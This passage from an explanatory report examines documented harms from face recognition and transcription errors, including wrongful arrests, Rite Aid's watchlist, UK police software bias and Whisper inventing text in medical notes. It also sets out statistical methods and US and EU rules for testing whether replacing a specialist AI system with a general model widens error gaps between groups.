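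Officers also overlooked visible differences. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

Campaigners against police face recognition often quote James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, on its unreliability. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, Craig estimates that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone. His estimate is not comparable with the error rates in NIST's tests. If a search returns 25 candidates and one is the right person, the search has succeeded, even though 96% of the candidates are wrong. The estimate is a good reason not to treat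 a candidate as an identification, but it doesn't measure the matcher's accuracy.

### Angela Lipps and the fake ID

The arrest of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, is unusually well documented because two police departments, her lawyers and the city have all given accounts. The case began with bank fraud in and around Fargo, North Dakota. A woman used a fake identity card at a bank in neighbouring West Fargo, and police there ran the card's photograph through Clearview AI, a specialist face matcher that searches billions of pictures taken from the internet. According to the West Fargo department, quoted in Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, the software found a potential suspect "with similar features to Angela Lipps". The department decided it did not have enough evidence to charge anyone but shared the result with Fargo police.

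Fargo's detectives then wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance pictures of the woman at the bank for its search, as the police chief, Dave Zibolski, later explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). West Fargo had submitted only the picture on the card, and people who use fake cards don't necessarily put their own faces on them.

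It is therefore unclear whether the software made an error. If the fraudster had put a picture of Lipps on the card, the match was correct, and the mistake was assuming that the woman on the card was the woman at the bank. If the card showed someone else, Clearview also produced a false match. A more accurate matcher would have prevented the arrest only in the second case.

A judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025, and officers arrested Lipps in Tennessee on 14 July. She spent more than three months in jail there before officers took her to North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. The face match did not account for all of that time. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that, according to her complaint, the Tennessee courts were also resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. Her lawyer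 later produced bank records indicating that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Prosecutors and the judge agreed to drop the charges on 23 December, and she left jail the next day, 163 days after her arrest.

Fargo police at first said they had used the right safeguards. In March 2026, Zibolski acknowledged errors and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. By then, his department had sent the surveillance pictures for the first time to the state's trained analysts, who returned other possible suspects.

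Lipps sued the city and a detective in September. She alleges that she did not resemble the woman in the surveillance footage and that the detective did not investigate properly before requesting the warrant. She does not accuse him of running the search himself. Fargo denies her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). Although Zibolski admitted mistakes, the city's legal liability has not been established.

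### What the race of those arrested can show

Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black. Yu and Wessler consider this unsurprising because tests have found higher false match rates for people of colour. Their explanation is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the arrests because nobody has published how many searches police ran for suspects of each race.

Suppose police run 700 searches for Black suspects and 300 for white suspects, and 1% of the searches in each group lead to a wrongful arrest. Seven of the ten people wrongly arrested will be Black, even though the error rate is the same for both groups. This outcome would still be unfair, since Black people would bear most of the harm. To correct it, police would have to change how they use searches, because a better matcher corrects unequal error rates but not unequal exposure to searches. The make-up of the photograph collection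 also affects who is wrongly arrested, as explained earlier in the discussion of one-to-many search.

The list also includes white people, among them Kimberlee Williams and Dillon. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes Dillon's race in its account of his suit. Their cases show that a false match followed by poor police work can get anyone arrested, but they are too few to show that the technology works equally well for all groups.

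### Rite Aid's watchlist

In shops, the same kind of software can harm people even when no one is arrested. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described one example in a December 2023 complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, the company used specialist face-matching software in hundreds of stores to compare customers with a watchlist of people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The list had tens of thousands of entries, and many of the pictures were poor-quality images from security cameras or employees' phones.

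When the system alerted staff to a match, they might follow the customer, search them, order them to leave or call the police. The FTC alleges that thousands of these alerts were false. In one case, an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, the system generated more than 900 alerts in five days for one person on the list, in more than 130 stores across the country. One person could not have made all those visits, so most of the alerts must have been wrong.

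The FTC also alleges that false alerts were more likely at stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. This compares neighbourhoods, not individual customers, so differences in cameras, lighting or staff could account for some of the gap. The choice of stores created a further disparity. According to the complaint, about 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. Stores in those other areas were thus about six times as likely to have the system, so even a matcher with equal error rates would have exposed their customers to more false accusations.

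Reuters had revealed the programme in July 2020, when Rite Aid said it had switched the cameras off. The settlement banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores. The FTC had access to the company's records and made detailed allegations, but no court tested the evidence.

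The FTC criticized Rite Aid for having no procedure for tracking how often its matches were wrong. The company therefore had little basis to judge whether a new version of the software, or a general model, would have produced more even error rates across groups of customers.

### The British police database

Records of American arrests contain no error rates by group, but a test of British police software does. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, ran the test for the Home Office, the interior ministry. It tested the face search in the Police National Database, which officers use to compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs. The search uses FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, a specialist matcher from the German company Cognitec.

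At a lower match threshold, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In 10,000 searches per group for people who are not in the database being searched, about 4 would return a false match for white people, 400 for Asian people and 550 for Black people. The rate for Black people was almost 140 times the rate for white people.

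The laboratory also found an error rate of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, a 25-fold difference between the sexes that the combined rate for Black people does not show. These ratios apply only at that threshold, and they are in the same range as the largest that NIST found for specialist search algorithms.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully argued against a stricter, more accurate threshold because it gave them fewer potential suspects. Under that threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. These figures include both correct and incorrect matches, so they don't show how many useful leads the forces lost. The forces' decision shows that an operator may knowingly accept a disparity in return for more leads, and could do so again with a different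 model.

The Home Office responded that it had tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. This may be a large improvement, but, as with the AUROC differences discussed earlier, a non-significant result does not prove that error rates are equal. The new algorithm's error rates for each group, and the number of searches used to calculate them, would be more informative.

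The APCC, the association of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces in England and Wales, described the findings as "a concerning in-built bias". It said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, which it attributed more to luck than to design. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

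The software's age was part of the problem. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and has since reached version 5.9. An organisation in this position has at least three options: raise the threshold, install a newer specialist system or switch to a general model. If it compares the general model only with its current software, it may credit the change of design with an improvement that a routine update would have brought.

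### Invented text in medical notes

The best-known case involving a broadly trained model is the use of OpenAI's Whisper in hospitals. Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a tool from Nabla to transcribe and summarise consultations. Nabla had built the tool on Whisper and tuned it on medical language, so it was an adapted domain foundation model rather than a general model used without further training. Nabla estimated that the tool had been used for about 7 million medical visits.

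The error was invented text, which Whisper can produce when the audio contains little usable information (see the section on speech recognition). Burke and Schellmann interviewed researchers and engineers who had found it in their own transcripts. One, who was studying public meetings, found invented text in eight out of every ten transcripts he inspected. These accounts show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but they are not estimates of how often it occurs in hospitals, because the recordings and model versions differed.

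Nabla said it knew Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem, and that clinicians had to review and approve the notes. OpenAI said it was continually studying how to reduce invented text, and it had advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings in its guidance. But a doctor reviewing a note from memory may not notice a plausible sentence that the patient never said. Nabla's tool also deleted the original audio, for what the company called data safety reasons, so nobody could later check a note against it.

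Burke and Schellmann documented widespread use of a model known to invent text, but they did not identify a patient injured because of an invented sentence. The evidence that some groups face a greater risk comes from Koenecke and colleagues' separate study of people with aphasia, which tested Whisper itself on research interviews, not Nabla's tool on consultations. It is reasonable to expect that patients who pause a lot would also have more invented text in their notes, but no published count of errors in hospital notes confirms this.

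### A video interview and a deaf applicant

A complaint about a job interview shows how hard it can be even to establish which system was in use. In March 2025 the ACLU and other groups filed it with Colorado and federal civil rights agencies on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman known as D.K., who worked for the software company Intuit and had applied for a promotion there. Intuit used an online video interview from HireVue, which sells automated hiring tools.

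The complaint alleges that D.K. asked for captions written by a person and that Intuit refused. Intuit then rejected her application, and the feedback advised her to practise "active listening". The groups argue that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and for people who are not white, and that the interview therefore discriminated against her.

Both companies called the complaint entirely without merit. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue said the complaint was mistaken about the technology, because Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment in the interview. If HireVue is right, no software scored D.K.'s answers, and the remaining dispute about speech recognition is over the captions she needed to follow the interview.

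The ACLU's announcement does not name the speech recogniser, so the case can't be used as evidence about either specialist or general models. The companies also dispute the allegations. The case does draw attention to deaf speakers, a group that most speech tests leave out. Neither Fair-Speech nor Common Voice reports errors for them.

### Why the counts cannot rank specialists and generalists

None of these cases involves a general model prompted to match a face, estimate an age or read a scan. This would be reassuring only if organisations had used such models as often as specialist systems, for equally serious decisions, and had kept equally good records.

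The number of wrongful arrests a system causes depends partly on how often it is used. Suppose specialist systems cause 16 known wrongful arrests in 10 million searches, and a general model causes one in 100,000 searches. The specialist systems cause 16 times as many wrongful arrests, but each search with the general model is about six times as likely to lead to one. Nobody has published the number of searches for the real systems.

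The kind of harm also affects how likely an error is to become public. When police arrest the wrong person, there is usually a warrant, a charge and a defence lawyer with a reason to ask questions. Sottile mentions a similar case from 2025, in which armed police handcuffed and searched a Baltimore County student after a security system mistook his empty Doritos bag for a gun. A missed melanoma is much less visible, because the patient may learn of it months later, if at all, and may never find out that software had analysed the photograph.

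Prompted models can be even harder to trace. A face matcher usually produces a score and a list of candidates, which investigators can save and a court can order them to hand over. A general model may return only a sentence, and the provider may have changed the model by the time anyone asks about it. If a shop assistant or a nurse uses an ordinary chat assistant, their employer may have no record of it.

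Case reports are better evidence of how people act on a system's output. In the American arrests, officers treated a lead as an identification despite policies and vendors' disclaimers against doing so, and a general model would not prevent this. Its fluent explanation might even make a wrong match more convincing. The earlier test of GPT-4o showed that a general model can also become less accurate when asked to explain a specialist system's verdict, so an investigator who asks one to explain an existing police match could mistake the answer for independent confirmation.

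### Incident data that would allow a comparison

To compare the two kinds of system, an organisation would need a harm rate for each group:

Harm rate = confirmed harmful errors affecting the group ÷ all uses of the system on that group

The public record lacks the denominator needed to calculate how often harm occurs. For police use, this would have to be a count of all searches, including those that found nobody and those whose results officers ignored, broken down by the race, sex and age of the person in the picture. Officers who know these details only from the picture should record them as estimates.

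Each report of an error would also need to identify the model, its version and its threshold or prompt, and include the original image or recording. It should list separately what the system returned, what a person decided and what later proved true. In the Lipps case, such a record would have shown at once that the search used a picture from a fake card. It might also have shown whether the software or the detectives made the mistake.

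Complaints alone would give a biased sample, because people with lawyers and time are more likely to make them. The organisation would also have to check a random sample of unchallenged outputs, including cases in which the system found no match or no disease. It would have to apply the same definition of harm to both systems and compare them on similar work. If police used a specialist system for robberies and a general model for lost property, the specialist system would cause more wrongful arrests even if it were more accurate.

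Fargo's police must now send every face recognition identification to a senior commander each month. That would help the department count its errors, but to calculate an error rate it would also have to log the searches that identified no one.

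## How to test a replacement before and after the switch

An organisation can find out how a replacement would affect its own users by running both systems on the same cases, as in the direct test outlined at the start. Grother and colleagues recommend that owners measure their own algorithm on their own images, even when NIST has published results for it. The example below is a hospital replacing a scan reader, but the steps also apply to a face matcher or a transcription service.

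### Setting up the comparison

The hospital starts by writing a test plan, like the one the ISO standard requires for biometric tests. The plan includes the largest difference between groups that the hospital will accept. The hospital has to choose this limit itself. In 2019, Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference for any biometric application. If the hospital chose the limit after seeing the results, it could easily pick one that the new system already meets.

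The hospital then collects consecutive cases, so that nobody can pick easy ones, and sets some aside for choosing thresholds. A suitable threshold is one at which the system flags 10% of patients without the disease. Once the thresholds are fixed, the hospital runs both systems on the remaining cases and records missed disease and false alarms for each group.

The test should cover the whole product, including the camera and any software that rejects poor pictures, because rejections can also be more common for some groups than others. When the system refuses to process a case, the test should count it as the outcome that person would face in practice, such as a manual check.

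Testing against hospital records can favour the old system. If the old system and the radiologist relying on it both missed a fracture, the record lists the patient as healthy, and a new system that finds the fracture appears to raise a false alarm. Doctors who have seen neither system's answer should therefore reread the scans. If their time is short, they can reread every scan on which the systems disagree and a random sample of the rest.

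### A worked example with two groups

The main result is the change in disparity:

Change in disparity = new gap − old gap

Each gap is group B's error rate minus group A's. Always subtracting the lower rate from the higher would hide it if the replacement changed which group had the higher error rate. The counts below are invented and are for patients who have the disease.

| | Group A | Group B |
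|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 500 |
| Missed by both systems | 60 | 50 |
| Missed only by the old system | 40 | 15 |
| Missed only by the new system | 20 | 25 |
| Old miss rate | 10% | 13% |
| New miss rate | 8% | 15% |
| Change | −2 points | +2 points |

The gap grows from 3 to 7 percentage points, so the change in disparity is +4 points. But the average miss rate falls from 11.0% to 10.3%, so a hospital that looked only at the average would approve the switch.

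To calculate a margin of error, let b be the number of patients whom only the old system missed, c the number whom only the new system missed, and n the group's size:

Variance of a group's change = [(b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)²] ÷ n

This gives 0.0000596 for group A and 0.0001592 for group B. The square root of their sum is 0.0148, or about 1.5 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change in disparity therefore runs from 1.1 to 6.9 points.

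If the hospital had tested each system on different patients, with the same group sizes and miss rates, the interval would have run from −1.0 to 9.0 points. The hospital could not have ruled out that the gap had stayed the same or shrunk. Separate tests are less precise because one system may happen to get harder cases. In a paired test, both systems are tested on the same cases, so the 110 patients whom both missed do not affect the measured change in the gap. Separate tests would need about three times as many patients to match the paired test's precision.

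The hospital should also look at each group's own change. The interval runs from a fall of 3.5 points to a fall of 0.5 for group A, and from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 4.5 for group B. The hospital can be fairly confident that the gap has widened, but less confident that group B is worse off than before. It would repeat the calculation for false alarms among patients without the disease.

The formula assumes that each patient appears once. If some patients have several scans, the hospital can draw patients at random, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculate the change each time. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. A transcription test would resample speakers the same way, and a face test would resample people.

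Group B accounts for almost three-quarters of the uncertainty in this example. Adding 500 patients from group B would narrow the margin from 2.9 to 2.3 points, whereas adding 1,000 from group A would narrow it only to 2.7.

### How many cases rule out a rare error

When a test finds no errors, the rule of three gives the highest error rate that is still plausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so:

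Upper 95% limit after no errors ≈ 3 ÷ n

Racial Faces in-the-Wild, one of the benchmarks that Öztürk and colleagues used, has 3,000 pairs of different people for each ethnic group. Even a matcher with no false matches on those pairs could still have a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. According to Grother and colleagues, the target for systems that check a claimed identity is typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, so the benchmark can confirm only the loosest of these targets. Confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pairs per group, and 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000.

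These are minimum numbers. A matcher with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of making no errors on 30,000 pairs, and even one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has only a 74% chance. The pairs are also rarely independent. Photographs of 250 people yield more than 31,000 pairs, but one person with a common type of face could cause many of the false matches.

Grother and colleagues calculate that in searches of a database of a million people, a false alarm in 1% of searches corresponds to a false match rate of about 1 in 100 million comparisons. No local test could measure a rate that low by comparing individual pairs. But the operator can run complete searches for people known not to be in the database, and 300 searches per group without a false alarm would support a false alarm rate below 1%.

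### Groups too small to test alone

A hospital that finds no missed disease among 30 patients from a small group has shown only that the miss rate is probably below 10%. Kunwor and colleagues call their comparison of skin tones statistically underpowered for the same reason.

Partial pooling can make small-group estimates steadier by combining the group's own rate with the overall rate:

Pooled estimate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

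The weight w is between 0 and 1, and a statistical model sets it higher for larger groups and when groups differ more from one another. Suppose a system misses 6 of 20 patients in a group (30%) and 10% of patients overall. With a weight of one-third, the pooled estimate is about 17%. Pooling makes the hospital less likely to overreact to a few unlucky cases. But if the system really does miss 30% of the group, pooling makes the problem look much smaller, so the hospital should publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimate.

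Several hospitals can also combine their results. Each should first calculate the change in disparity among its own patients, and then they can average the changes. Pooling all the patients first could create a difference between groups that exists at none of the hospitals, as happened with the Boston and Stanford X-rays. For very small groups, doctors can review each error, which won't produce a reliable error rate but may reveal a common cause.

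### Testing the prompt as part of the system

If the replacement is a prompted model, the prompt is part of the system, as the threshold is. A hospital should record the prompt's full text along with the model version and settings. It should choose between prompt wordings using the cases it set aside for choosing thresholds. If it instead picked the wording that did best on the final test cases, the test results would overstate how well the system performs.

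After the main test, running the other prompt wordings on the same cases shows how much the result depends on the wording. If group B's miss rate ranges from 12% to 18% across wordings, a 2-point change from the old system is weak evidence about general models as a class, though it still describes performance with the chosen prompt. Running the chosen prompt several times also shows how often the model changes its answer to the same case.

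Testers should also count unusable answers, such as the missing scores in the face-matching test by Öztürk and colleagues. If the hospital would send such cases to a doctor, they should report how often each group has to wait for a doctor.

### Silent updates and monitoring after launch

A provider can change a hosted model without the customer doing anything, as AWS did when it rebuilt its transcription service. Medical device manufacturers can face the same problem. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the paper recognises that the model's developer, rather than the device's manufacturer, may initiate a change. The FDA also asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach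 for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

A customer can detect many unannounced model updates by rerunning a fixed set of stored cases every week. By the rule of three, if an update alters 1% of the answers for a group, 300 cases from that group have a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer. The customer needs to know how often answers vary without an update, or it will mistake ordinary variation for a new model. When more answers change than usual, it should repeat the full paired test. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes would be better still, but the customer should keep running the weekly check in case the provider fails to report an update.

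Before launch, the new system can process live cases while staff keep using the old one and do not see the new output. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists this approach, called shadow deployment, among the FDA's possible ways of confirming performance. Shadow deployment tests the new system on current cameras and patients at little risk to anyone.

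According to Applied Clinical Trials, the options in the FDA's paper for monitoring a system after launch include periodic retesting against preset limits, clinician review of sampled cases, and checks for declining performance. Small samples reveal problems slowly. Suppose 2% of the scans that a system leaves unflagged show missed disease. A monthly review of 100 unflagged scans per group will find about two such cases, and four could easily occur by chance. Over a year, 48 cases instead of the expected 24 would be clear evidence that something had changed. The hospital should therefore add up results over months as well as watch for sudden jumps. It should also decide beforehand what would make it return to the old system, and keep that system available long enough to do so.

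### What to do if the gap widens

Tuning the new model on local cases is a reasonable first response if it was trained on too few examples of group B's illnesses, accents or cameras. A small number of labelled examples may be enough, as in the skin tests, which used ten per category. But tuning on the easiest data to obtain can widen the gap, as happened when researchers tuned CLIP's prompts on European household photographs. The hospital needs tuning examples from the group the model serves worst, and new cases for repeating the paired test.

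Changing the threshold costs less. Grother and colleagues describe a face matcher with a target false match rate of 1 in 5,000, which one group meets while another has a rate of 1 in 1,000. Raising the threshold for everyone can bring the second group's rate down to the target, but the system will then reject more genuine users from both groups. The operator might instead accept the second group's higher false match rate if people from that group rarely use the system, as in Grother and colleagues' example of elderly people entering a nightclub. That is easier to defend for a nightclub than for a hospital, where an error can seriously harm a patient even if the hospital sees few people from that group.

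Separate thresholds could bring both groups to the target without turning away more genuine users from the first group. Grother and colleagues reject the idea for identity checks because a passport gate would need to know each traveller's group, perhaps from a code in the passport, and its operator would have to find the right threshold for every group. They also expect criminals to seek out stolen passports from countries with low thresholds. This last objection is weaker if the operator has set the thresholds correctly, because an impostor who resembles the passport's owner in age, sex and ethnicity then has the same chance of success in every group.

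The practical objections to separate thresholds are stronger. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of 1 in 5,000 takes at least 15,000 pairs from each group. People of mixed ancestry may also not fit any of the categories. In medicine, a separate threshold could reduce missed disease in group B, but more healthy patients in that group would have unnecessary follow-up tests. Setting a threshold for each type of scan, as in the earlier X-ray example, would avoid sorting patients by group.

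The hospital could also run both systems and flag a patient if either one does. In the worked example, this would miss only the patients whom both systems missed, 6% of group A and 10% of group B. Both groups would have fewer missed cases than under either system alone, and the gap between them would be 4 percentage points. However, there would be more false alarms. If each system flags 10% of healthy patients, the two together will flag between 10% and 20%, depending on how often they flag the same people.

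A face matcher can do the opposite and require two matches. Grother and colleagues suggest combining face and iris recognition, because one earlier study found that false iris matches were no more common among people of the same sex, age and race. Requiring both to match would greatly reduce false matches, but it would also reject anyone whom either test failed to recognise.

Finally, the hospital could keep the specialist system for the cases it handles better. Using the new system for group A and the old one for group B would give miss rates of 8% and 13%. The gap would be 5 points, wider than the original 3, but neither group would be worse off than before. Sorting patients by group raises the same objections as separate thresholds. Choosing the system by type of scan or suspected disease would be easier to justify. For example, a clinic might keep its specialist cancer model for moles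 and use a broader model for rashes.

### What US and EU rules require when the model changes

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the FDA if a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new submission for each one. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact.

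The previous version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends comparing each modified device with both the original version and the most recent one. Without the comparison to the original, five updates that each widened a gap by 1 point could all look acceptable, even though they added 5 points in total. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria beforehand. If the modified device fails them and the manufacturer cannot resolve the reasons, it records the failure and does not release the change. Test data should represent the intended patients by race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age, and should generally come from different sites than the training data.

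These recommendations are not binding, but manufacturers are legally required to make a new submission for a significant change. The FDA wants plans to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a plan written for retraining a specialist model would probably not cover replacing it with a general one. The guidance is also addressed to manufacturers, so a hospital that switches from one authorised product to another cannot rely on it to ensure that the two are compared on the hospital's own patients.

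Rules for generative models are less settled. The FDA states that its August 2026 discussion paper, which was open for comment until 19 October, is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the paper proposes evaluating the final device as users would encounter it, "not the foundation model standing alone". The final device is also the right thing to test for disparities, because the prompt and threshold can change each group's errors. For later changes to a device, Arnold & Porter describe options ranging from internal documentation to FDA authorisation before release. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the FDA planned to draft guidance on generative AI during the 2027 fiscal year. The agency also planned to finalise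 its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and systems that identify people by their faces at a distance. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. They need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing a specialist model with a general one could well qualify. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so providers need to check which date applies to their type of system.
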